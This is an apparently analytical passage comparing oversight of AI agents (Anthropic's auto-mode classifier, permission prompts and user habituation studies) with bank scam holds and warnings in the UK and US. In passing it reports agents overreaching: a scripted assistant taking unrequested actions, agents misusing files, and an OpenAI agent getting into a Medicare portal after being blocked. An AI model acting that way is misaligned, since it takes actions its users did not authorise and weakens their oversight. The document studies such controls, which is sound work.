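Because the agent can carry on after a denial, a false stop usually leads to one retry. But auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 denials in a session, or ends the run if nobody is there. False stops alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 harmless actions on average with the full pipeline, but after only about 235 with the first stage alone, which a long job could easily reach.

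### When a stop is worth its cost

A designer can work out how likely harm must be to justify an interruption. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *c* the loss from stopping a harmless action, and *e* the probability that stopping a harmful action averts the harm.

If the control lets the action run, the expected loss is *pL*. If it interrupts, there are two ways to lose. The action may be harmless, with probability 1 − *p*, and the stop then costs *c*. Or it may be harmful and the stop may fail, with probability *p*(1 − *e*), and the loss is still *L*. Interrupting is cheaper when

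(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*c* < *peL*. Solving for *p* gives the stopping rule:

***p* > *c* / (*c* + *eL*)**

Take the £2,400 invoice, and suppose that a false stop costs £5 of the developer's time. The threshold then depends on how well the stop works:

| Chance that the stop averts the harm (*e*) | Interrupt if the probability of harm exceeds |
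|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2%, or about 1 in 480 |
| 50% | 0.4%, or about 1 in 240 |
| 13.6% | 1.5%, or about 1 in 66 |
| 2% | 9.4%, or about 1 in 11 |

The third row uses the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught when Anthropic showed them permission prompts. A weak stop raises the threshold because it disrupts legitimate users as much as a strong one would, while most harmful actions still go ahead. If a stop never averts any harm, the threshold reaches 100% and interrupting is never worthwhile.

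If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, an action that the classifier's first stage flags has about a 1% chance of being harmful. For the £2,400 payment, that chance is high enough to justify a hold that reliably exposes a false account number, but not a prompt that catches only 13.6% of bad payments. For an action that could cost at most £50, even a stop that always works is justified only if the chance of harm is above 9%. Only the full pipeline's flags meet that threshold, since about 17% of the actions it flags are harmful.

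Of the three sorting tests, reversibility and reach largely determine *L*, and authorisation affects *p*. Anthropic similarly separated severity from authorisation when it graded the harm in real Claude Code sessions. It scored severity from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company, and used another scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

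The calculation isn't useful for the most severe harms. Suppose a false stop costs £5 and the possible loss is £5 million. If stopping always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds one in a million, but no classifier tested on a few thousand cases can estimate a probability that small. A fixed rule that always blocks or holds the action makes more sense, and it can still let a person carry out the action deliberately.

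For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This delay barely inconveniences a legitimate user, so it can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. However, *e* is close to zero if nobody is watching.

The rule also treats each stop separately, although stops affect one another. A single retry does little harm, but the twentieth denial can end the job, so *c* rises as false stops accumulate. Repeated prompts can also make users less careful, which lowers *e*. Both effects raise the threshold, so a designer who calculates it from a single stop will interrupt too often.

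### How rare scams are among British payments

Banks face a much lower base rate than in the agent example. Frontier Economics counted an average of about 35,000 scam transactions a month after October 2024, down from about 40,000 in 2023. Pay.UK's *Payment Statistics March 2026* (2026) records 5.66 billion Faster Payments over the preceding twelve months, or about 472 million a month, so roughly 1 payment in 13,500 (0.0074%) is a scam. The scam count covers a slightly earlier period, but the monthly average of 456 million payments in *Payment Statistics October 2025* (2025), which is a closer match, gives a similar rate of about 1 in 13,000.

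The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within three months, which made up 84% of reported cases in 2023, and its data came from firms that handle 95% of payments. Correcting for both gives about 1 in 11,000. This still leaves out scams that victims never report and those that banks' existing controls stop before any money moves.

About 74 in every million payments are scams. A bank that screened a million payments with the error rates of auto mode's full pipeline would catch about 61 of those scams and wrongly stop about 4,000 legitimate payments. Across the country, that would mean nearly 1.9 million false stops a month. A bank therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than a coding agent does, especially since a customer whose payment is on hold can't retry it another way within seconds.

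Older figures from the trade body UK Finance, in a paper urging the Treasury to allow longer holds, suggest that banks kept their alerts rare. In 2021, about 1 Faster Payment in 10,000 was an APP scam. Banks' systems raised alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments, or 4 to 20 alerts for every scam that got through. Some of those alerts stopped other scams, so the figures don't show how many were false.

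### From fixed amounts to risk scores

The simplest way for a bank to choose which payments to check is to set an amount and check everything above it. Some banks told Frontier Economics that they had moved away from such thresholds and now decide when to intervene by analysing the type of scam, the value of the payment and the customer's risk. Most firms in the evaluation also reported better monitoring, including more detailed customer profiles.

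The size of a payment is a poor guide to whether it is a scam. In 2021, seven firms with about 85% of the market found that purchase scams under £300, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 45% of their APP scam cases. UK Finance points out that many such payments look like normal spending. A threshold high enough to let everyday shopping through would miss these scams but still stop many genuine house deposits. Investment scams made up 6% of cases but 22% of the money lost.

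A risk score combines several signs, each weak by itself. UK Finance describes a typical high-risk payment as one that uses most of the customer's savings and goes to a firm outside the Confirmation of Payee scheme, at a destination with many recent fraud reports. It estimated that fewer than 1% to 3% of payments would fit this profile.

Even with a very good profile, banks would stop mostly honest customers. At the 2021 scam rate, if 1% of payments fitted the profile and these included every scam, only about 1 in 100 of them would be a scam. Whether that justifies a hold depends on the size of the payment. If a false hold costs £5 and a hold averts half the scams it catches, the stopping rule justifies holding a £20,000 investment when the chance of a scam is above about 1 in 2,000, so 1 in 100 is easily enough. For a £250 purchase, the threshold is about 1 in 26, so the bank should let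 the payment go through unless it has stronger evidence.

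## Asking the user to confirm

A confirmation prompt works only if the person reads it, understands it and rejects the action when they should. When a prompt gave people the chance to stop a bad action, they did so about 14% of the time in one 2026 experiment and about 60% in another.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment with a coding agent that asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know which behaviour mattered.

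When asked to confirm a dangerous command, users stopped it 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Users stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which is enough to reconstruct the whole comparison:

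| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Having a person also review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, but would have required a prompt for nearly every action.

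The study has clear limits. Anthropic sells the product that uses the classifier, and it published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine might read commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and an overreaching command that looks like routine work would probably be harder to spot.

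### Approval in ordinary work

In real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a user who read every word would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may simply prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it does suggest that they read plans closely enough to object.

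Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment's but is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

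Developers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests.

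About 77% of people in the survey also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it only works if the dangerous request looks unusual. The figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

*Habituation*, the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly, may also affect people who have far more information than a one-line prompt provides. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record.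 Between the first and last tenths of their experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. But the agents may have improved, as all four of the main ones were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. However, better code would also get fewer comments, so Yu and colleagues can't tell whether reviewers were paying less attention or had good reason to trust the agents more.

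Browser makers dealt with habituation long before AI agents existed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that users click through more than 90% of warnings about a website's security certificate. That rate can change, since the research reviewed by Salerno and colleagues found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings but also respond differently depending on how a warning is presented.

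### An assistant that asks in plain words

Yan tested whether people without a software background could supervise an everyday assistant. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised a scripted day in which the assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and finalized their travel plans. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach. Each prompt described the action in a short sentence, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip".

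There were three permission designs. In the first, the participant approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 actions by itself and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. In the third, the participant set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories of consequence.

| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
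|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap in the original randomised sample, which had only 16 people in the standing-rules group. The difference between standing rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

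The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most overreaching actions prompted them to confirm. They approved 133 of those 199 prompts. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach and nothing useful, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known this in advance, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. But participants were prompted 56 times to approve something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do, and they approved it 24 times.

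It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so the remaining decisions may have come from less cautious participants. This can't explain the whole gap, because the group that wrote rules blocked less overreach even counting its automatic blocks. Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, so a designer can't treat that feeling as evidence that a design protects users.

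In the automated review group, the model identified every overreaching action, but participants approved almost half of them. Blocking all 10 referred actions would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions the user wanted: binning a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Asking participants allowed those three to go ahead but lost much of the protection that blocking would have given.

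### Why people caught more in Yan's study

People stopped more than four times as large a share of the bad actions in Yan's case-by-case group as in Anthropic's experiment. The conditions were very different:

| | Anthropic | Yan, case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt described | A command | An effect, in everyday words |
| Length | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 prompts |
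| Participant's job | Coding work | Supervising the assistant |
| Bad actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Session length probably explains the least. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Even if that rate had held all session, they would have approved about five in six.

The frequency of bad actions could matter much more. Someone who has just approved 40 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. In Yan's study, a questionable action came up every two or three prompts, so participants soon learned that the assistant needed watching. But this effect has limits, because people blocked no more of the overreaching actions when automated review raised their share of the prompts from 39% to 70%.

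The wording must also have helped. Anyone can judge "Read your private messages", but even a professional has to decode a shell command to see its danger. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, which is enough time to think about a sentence but not to work through a script.

Yan's participants also knew what to look for. Yan had told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Before they started, Yan also asked them eight questions about what an assistant should do by itself, with examples such as publishing an update nobody had requested. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had coding work to do, and the prompts interrupted it.

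The two studies also counted different things as failures. A participant who approved the $12 insurance may have wanted it. Thirty of the 34 people in the case-by-case group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which few people would call dangerous. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach, and 79% of participants refused to let the assistant announce their trip publicly. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. A coding agent's prompts are closer to Anthropic's conditions, though bad actions are probably even rarer.

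### What a command conceals

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to make a real decision. The reports show how prompts fail but not how often, because people mostly post about things that went wrong.

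In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The confirmation prompt displayed a string of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can reach. One sentence could have told the user that the commands would change a single word in one named file.

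Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A command that builds a program may also run code from a malicious package, which can read the user's private login key. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show the harmful code.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that prompts the user about the effects of commands. If any program started by the agent tries to open the login key, YoloFS prompts the user for permission to read that file, whatever command led to it. It keeps ordinary changes in a temporary area, where the user can review them together at the end. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents could see what their commands had changed, and they corrected the damage in 8. The changes from the other 3 stayed in the temporary area, where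 the user could still reject them, though this again depends on somebody reading the list.

### Checking the name on the account

Confirmation of Payee is the closest thing banks have to a prompt about effects. The customer types the payee's name, and the service checks it against the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. The largest payment firms introduced it first, from 2019, and it now covers about 99% of Faster Payments transactions, according to Frontier Economics. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports more than two million checks a day across over 320 organisations.

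The check can expose a fraudster who poses as someone the customer knows but supplies a different account. With the forged hosting invoice, the developer would type the hosting firm's name and learn that the account belongs to somebody else, which they could not have learned from the email.

The check doesn't help when the fraudster uses a matching name. Someone who pays a stranger for a laptop that doesn't exist may see a match, because the account belongs to the person who advertised it. Purchase scams like this are common, so the check misses much APP fraud. Some victims also ignore a mismatch because the fraudster has told them to expect one.

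There is no good estimate of how much fraud Confirmation of Payee prevents. The Payment Systems Regulator calls it a "significant success story", but supports this with figures on coverage and use. Frontier Economics treated the service as background and did not evaluate it. Banks introduced the check at different times, but comparing those that had it with those that didn't could overstate its effect on fraud nationally, because fraudsters could have directed victims to accounts at banks without it.

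### Trials of scam warnings

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings in a large randomised experiment. It asked UK adults to use an imitation banking app to pay for a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One of the three requests was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could notice. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

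The experiment compared eight versions of the app. The control version showed warnings similar to those banks already used. Others added text about the money the customer could lose and about what other people do, or added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. Half the versions also assessed the payment's risk and showed warnings mainly when the payment looked suspicious.

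The added text reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18% compared with the control version. When the fraud came in the third payment, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that people had already begun to ignore the message. Prominent buttons combined with risk-based warnings cut the share by 81%. The buttons' effect reached 94% when the fraud came in the third payment.

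Akesson and colleagues expected the buttons to help because some customers distrust the person pressing them for money but don't see how to stop, and because postponing the payment removes the time pressure that fraudsters rely on. An agent's user is seldom under such pressure, so the same buttons might help them less.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real banking either. One payment in three was fraudulent in the experiment, compared with about one in 13,500 Faster Payments, and nobody was on the phone urging the participants to continue. Akesson and colleagues chose an online experiment partly because a live one might need many millions of payments. At the real fraud rate, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting an 18% reduction would need about 6 million payments in each group. Detecting an 81% reduction would take only about 200,000 per group, which a large bank could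 collect quickly. It would be harder to identify which payments were scams, since that depends on victims noticing and reporting them.

A live test is possible in principle. *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (Li and Meng, 2023) registers a randomised trial on a major Chinese payment platform to compare a standard warning, one tailored to the payment's purpose and recipient, and a spoken one. The registration describes the design but gives no results.

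Banks' own figures are harder to interpret. National Australia Bank (NAB) alerts customers when a payment looks out of character or raises scam concerns. NAB (2024) reported that customers abandoned more than A$100 million in payments in the alerts' first 15 months. NAB's later *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* reported A$48.5 million for November and December 2024.

An abandoned payment may not be a prevented scam. The customer may have given up on a genuine purchase, paid in another way or been about to change their mind anyway. Without a comparison group, the total includes false stops as if they were successes. The monthly amount more than tripled between the two periods, but this could reflect more alerts, more scams or Christmas shopping as easily as better warnings.

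### What makes a prompt worth showing

Prompts should be rare, because users learn from each unnecessary one that the next is probably unnecessary too. If Claude Code asked the user about the actions its classifier now blocks, the earlier example of 10 harmful actions in 10,000 would produce about 48 prompts, about 8 of them for harmful actions. That is far better than asking about thousands of commands. But Yan's participants approved nearly half the overreach that a model had flagged for them, so designers should still block actions that are clearly out of bounds. Prompts work better when the user can supply missing information, such as whether they meant the shared copies of the branches or only the local ones.

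Software can also prompt less often by remembering the user's earlier answers. Yan suggests that it could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular colleague. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a settled preference. Yan's proposal partly addresses this by asking the user to confirm the rule, but a user who has stopped reading prompts may not read that one either. It therefore makes sense to offer such rules only for actions that are easy to undo.

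A confirmation prompt should state the effect of the action. The raw command for the branch deletion shows only six branch names. A more useful prompt would say: "Delete six branches from the shared server. Two contain a colleague's work that is not saved in any other branch." Ordinary code can look up both facts before the prompt appears. The agent shouldn't write the description, because if it has misunderstood the task, its description will repeat the mistake. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the user can reverse the action and how. The prompt can link to the raw command for anyone who wants to inspect it.

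Some decisions are easier to make before the work starts. A user who reviews a plan makes one judgement about the whole task, described in terms close to their own, instead of dozens about individual commands. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users do exercise this judgement. But a plan can also reassure people too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal could have offered an unobjectionable plan to look up spending statistics, because the trouble started only when the portal blocked it.

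Approving a plan therefore protects the user only if something checks the agent's later actions against it. If the developer approved deleting local branches and the agent then sends a command to the shared server, the harness can stop the command and ask about that one difference. Such a prompt would be rare, and the developer could answer it without knowing how to read the command.

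## Delays and holds on bank payments

Customers who see a scam warning have to reconsider the payment while the fraudster may still be on the phone to them. A hold stops the money from leaving whatever they decide at that moment, and it gives the bank time to learn something it did not know when the payment began. Without a hold, a Faster Payment becomes final within seconds, too quickly for anyone at the bank to look at it.

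Banks have good reason to act before that point, because they rarely get the money back afterwards. Frontier Economics reports that since the UK's refund rules changed in October 2024, sending banks have recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable scam claims. They recovered nothing in 72% of claims.

### What a bank does with the time

When a bank holds a payment, its staff usually phone the customer. If a criminal has broken into the account, the call reveals the fraud because the customer says they never made the payment. In APP fraud, the customer did make the payment and will confirm it, so staff have to ask what led to it. If the bank held the developer's £2,400 payment to the hosting firm, for example, staff could ask where the account number came from. If the developer said it came from an email last week, both the developer and the bank would have a reason to check it.

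Bankers call the harder conversations with scam victims "breaking the spell". The victim of a romance or investment scam may have trusted the fraudster for months and be determined to pay. Banks told Frontier Economics that such a case can take several calls with experienced staff, some lasting hours, and that some customers still refuse to believe they are being deceived.

One large bank spent £3.6 million on additional and more senior staff for this work, which raised its capacity by 42%. It had also been buying better detection software since 2021. By 2025 it was detecting 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payments completed, up from about 37%. Its staff could do nothing about the other 47%, however good they became at convincing customers that they were being scammed, because the bank never suspected those payments.

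Fraudsters also phone people and claim to be their bank, so customers have reason to distrust the call that a hold is meant to allow. Another bank introduced new detection rules for this kind of scam and an indicator in its app that shows whether the bank is really on the line. Reports of bank impersonation fell by more than 70%, but the figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

In the United States, some firms can also phone a *trusted contact*, a person the customer has named for this role. The contact cannot see or control the account. Staff can tell the contact that the customer may be the target of a scam and suggest that the two of them talk. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) gives the example of a widower who asks to withdraw a large sum for someone he has never met in person. His adviser phones his son or daughter, who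 can often talk him out of it. The firm doesn't have to call, which matters because the trusted contact is sometimes the thief.

Finally, the bank can check the account that would receive the money. Some banks buy risk scores for destination accounts from outside firms. The receiving bank can more easily tell whether money leaves the account as soon as it arrives. But banks told Frontier Economics that they still share little information in real time and that efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

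Many receiving banks now also freeze suspicious money on arrival while they check it, and some trace the accounts it would go to next. This gives the victim a second chance after the payment has become final for the sender. The low recovery rate suggests that the money has usually been moved by then.

### The British power to hold a payment

The UK's power to hold suspicious payments came into force on 30 October 2024. For a payment ordered on a Monday, the power extends the bank's deadline from the end of Tuesday to the end of Friday. People usually describe these three extra business days as "72 hours". Weekends don't count, so an order received on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday.

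The government wanted to give banks time to investigate complex cases while disrupting as few legitimate payments as possible. A bank can use the power only when it has grounds for suspicion, so it cannot impose a general cooling-off period on every customer who sends a large sum to a new payee.

The evidence on how much banks use holds is only indirect. Frontier Economics collected accounts of new fraud controls from 23 payment firms. Eight said that since April 2023 they had begun holding or pausing high-risk outgoing payments while they investigated. Twenty had improved their own monitoring of outgoing payments, and about 15 had changed their warnings. Frontier sorted the firms' written answers into these categories itself and treats the totals as illustrative.

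A count of firms also doesn't measure how many payments they hold, for how long, or how many of those payments turn out to be scams. Some of the eight firms may have started holding payments before the new power existed, and they don't need that power for a hold that ends by the next business day.

Banks probably reserve long holds for large payments. Several told Frontier that purchase scams and single small payments rarely look unusual enough to justify intervening. One bank described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent", because alerts on small one-off payments could overwhelm its staff or obstruct too many honest customers.

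### American laws on suspicious withdrawals

The strongest evidence on holds comes from the United States, where states introduced laws on them at different times. *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023) uses those differences in timing to measure the laws' effects.

The laws follow a model that the association of state securities regulators approved in January 2016. Financial professionals already had to report suspicious withdrawals to the US Treasury, but a report did little to limit the loss once the money had gone. The model law let them contact a trusted person, which privacy rules had made difficult. It also let them hold a withdrawal for a maximum of 15 to 25 days if they reasonably believed someone was exploiting an older client.

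A firm that holds a withdrawal must investigate it and send the results to the state securities regulator and the agency that protects vulnerable adults. But firms don't have to hold withdrawals, and the law doesn't reward them for doing so or penalise them for choosing not to.

By the end of 2020, 30 states had such provisions. Three had passed them before the model existed, and the other 27 passed them between 2016 and 2020. Most states gave the power only to securities firms. Rininger (2023) lists Delaware, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Washington as the states that extended it to banks and credit unions, with Nevada joining them in 2023. The study is therefore mostly about withdrawals from investment accounts, and only partly about everyday bank payments.

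#### How the study worked

The August 2022 draft, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022), mainly uses monthly counts, by county, of suspected elder financial abuse that financial firms reported to the Treasury. The data cover 3,139 counties from January 2014 to December 2020. The average county had 1.3 reports a month, and about 80% of the monthly counts were zero.

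Carlin and colleagues compared the change in reports in states that adopted the law with the change in states that had not, because reports were rising across the country and a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. For example, if reports rose from 1 to 2 a month in a county without the law and from 1 to 1.8 in a county with it, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.2 reports a month, even though reports rose in both counties.

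The analysis controlled for fixed differences between counties, nationwide changes in each month, and each county's earlier trend. It also controlled for the size of the older population and for its average age, sex, marriage rate, education, income, debts and credit scores.

This design works only if the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the laws. Their trends were similar before the laws, and neither the amount of abuse nor the age or wealth of a state's population predicted when it would adopt. The result held when the researchers dropped any single state, and when they compared only closely matched counties in different states. About three-quarters of the estimate's weight came from comparing adopting states with states that never adopted, which is the cleanest comparison available. The fall in that comparison was larger, at 0.25 reports a month compared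 with 0.19 overall.

#### What changed

In the published version, reports of abuse fell by 15% relative to their average level, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers work. The August 2022 draft found a similar average fall, of 14.3%, with the effect growing from 9% after one year to 23% after two. The first draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), found only 4% to 6% fewer suspected cases.

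The Treasury reports don't fully measure what a hold achieves, because a firm must report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more even if it was only attempted. A hold that stops a $20,000 theft still produces a report. The fall in reports must therefore come from abuse that nobody attempted, or that somebody stopped while the sums were still small. Carlin and colleagues think both happened, because a relative who hears about the new safeguards may decide not to try. Large thefts that firms stopped with a hold don't contribute to the fall, so the study may understate the direct effect of holds.

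The researchers also looked at crimes that police had reported to the FBI, in case firms had just become less inclined to report. These data include only cases in which the victim lost money. The researchers compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. In the August 2022 draft, financial crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% after one year and 7.2% after two. The fall was larger for losses above about $700, which are more likely to pass through an adviser or broker. The published abstract also reports a drop in these crimes.

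The results are less clear about scams by strangers. Reports from banks, which mostly concerned theft by relatives and carers, fell, but reports from money-transfer businesses, which mostly concerned overseas scams, did not. The researchers expected this because such businesses employ few advisers or brokers, but it means the study provides little evidence about customers deceived by distant fraudsters.

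According to Rice Business, cases involving credit and debit cards also fell significantly, even though an adviser who holds a withdrawal from an investment account does not stop a card payment. Part of the effect must therefore have come from deterrence or from the adviser's conversations with the client, unless the adopting states differed in a way the controls missed.

#### Advisers and brokers

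An investment adviser manages a client's wealth and has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. A broker buys and sells securities for clients, usually for a commission, and had a weaker duty to them at the time. About 85% of advisers are also registered as brokers.

Reports fell more in counties with more advisers per head, and also in counties with more brokers. When Carlin and colleagues put both numbers into one model, an increase of one standard deviation in advisers per head was associated with 0.58 fewer reports a month, and the figure for brokers was 0.34. Only the adviser figure was statistically significant.

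This is probably because advisers know their clients better. They meet with clients regularly to plan their finances, so they can better tell which withdrawals are unusual for them. Brokers more often handle single transactions and have less time for each client. In 2015, advisory firms with many staff who also worked as brokers served 60% more clients per employee.

A national rule gave brokers similar powers in February 2018. If brokers had been responsible for much of the benefit, states that adopted their own laws after that date should have gained less from them than states that adopted them earlier. The gains did not differ significantly between the two groups.

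Still, the study doesn't rule out an effect from brokers. Counties with many advisers also tend to have many brokers, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the estimate for brokers is so imprecise that their effect could be substantial. Firms that are purely brokers file only 1.5% of the reports, too few to show much.

#### The hold or the phone call

The laws introduced the trusted contact and the hold together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases in the state end with a call to a trusted contact, and that the hold is a last resort. This is one official's estimate, but it suggests that the power to place a hold often works even when nobody uses it. A client who insists on paying supposed taxes on a lottery prize may listen more carefully to a broker who could refuse to release the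 money.

Carlin and colleagues decided against counting the holds because firms' records of them were often incomplete or missing. They also thought a count would miss the abuse that the new powers had deterred.

They found no sign that professionals abused the power. Neither customer complaints nor regulatory action against advisers increased in the states that adopted it.

### The fall in British scam losses

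The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the UK requirement that banks refund most victims of APP fraud, in force from 7 October 2024, and the publication of each large bank's fraud figures. Frontier Economics published the evaluation on 1 July 2026. It did not assess banks' power to hold payments, although it covers the period in which they began to use that power.

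Frontier could not copy the American study design because the refund requirement took effect for every firm at the same time, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Instead, Frontier set out how the policy should work and looked for evidence at each step, using payment data, a survey and 25 interviews.

To measure losses, Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid. It compared April to December 2023 with the year starting in October 2024, and left out the months between because banks were already preparing for the new rules. Victims report some scams long after they pay, so it counted only those reported within six months of payment. It also adjusted for the summer peak in losses.

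On this basis, losses fell by £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the preparation period by three months in either direction gives a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116, so the result doesn't come from people making fewer payments.

The six-month window may make the fall look somewhat larger than it was. Frontier finished collecting data in February 2026, so it could follow a payment made at the end of September 2025 for only about five months. The latest scams therefore had less time to be discovered than those from 2023.

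#### Why UK Finance's figures went up

In June 2026, a few weeks before the evaluation appeared, UK Finance reported that APP scam losses had risen by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. The two sets of figures answer different questions:

| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Date given to a scam | When the victim paid | When the bank closed the claim |
| Periods compared | April–December 2023 and October 2024–September 2025 | 2024 and 2025 |
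| Scams that come to light slowly | Left out after six months | Included, but under a later date |
| Consumer losses on domestic Faster Payments | Down 21% | Up 20% |

The difference matters most for investment scams. Many victims take 18 months or longer to report these scams, according to a claims company that gave data on 594 cases to Frontier. A claim that a bank closed in 2025 may therefore concern a payment from 2023, before the new rules could have had any effect.

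To test this explanation, Frontier sorted its data by the date of the claim. On that basis, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose 21% between the same periods. The close match is good evidence that both sources cover the same claims.

But it also shows that investment scams cannot be the whole explanation, since claims rose even without them. Some romance scams also come to light slowly, and losses may have increased late in 2025, after the period that Frontier studied. The number of scam payments had already begun to climb in spring 2025 and reached 44,600 that June, above its 2023 peak, although most of the increase was in low-value scams. Losses were probably lower in the first year of the new rules, but whether they stayed lower is less certain.

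#### How much of the fall came from holds

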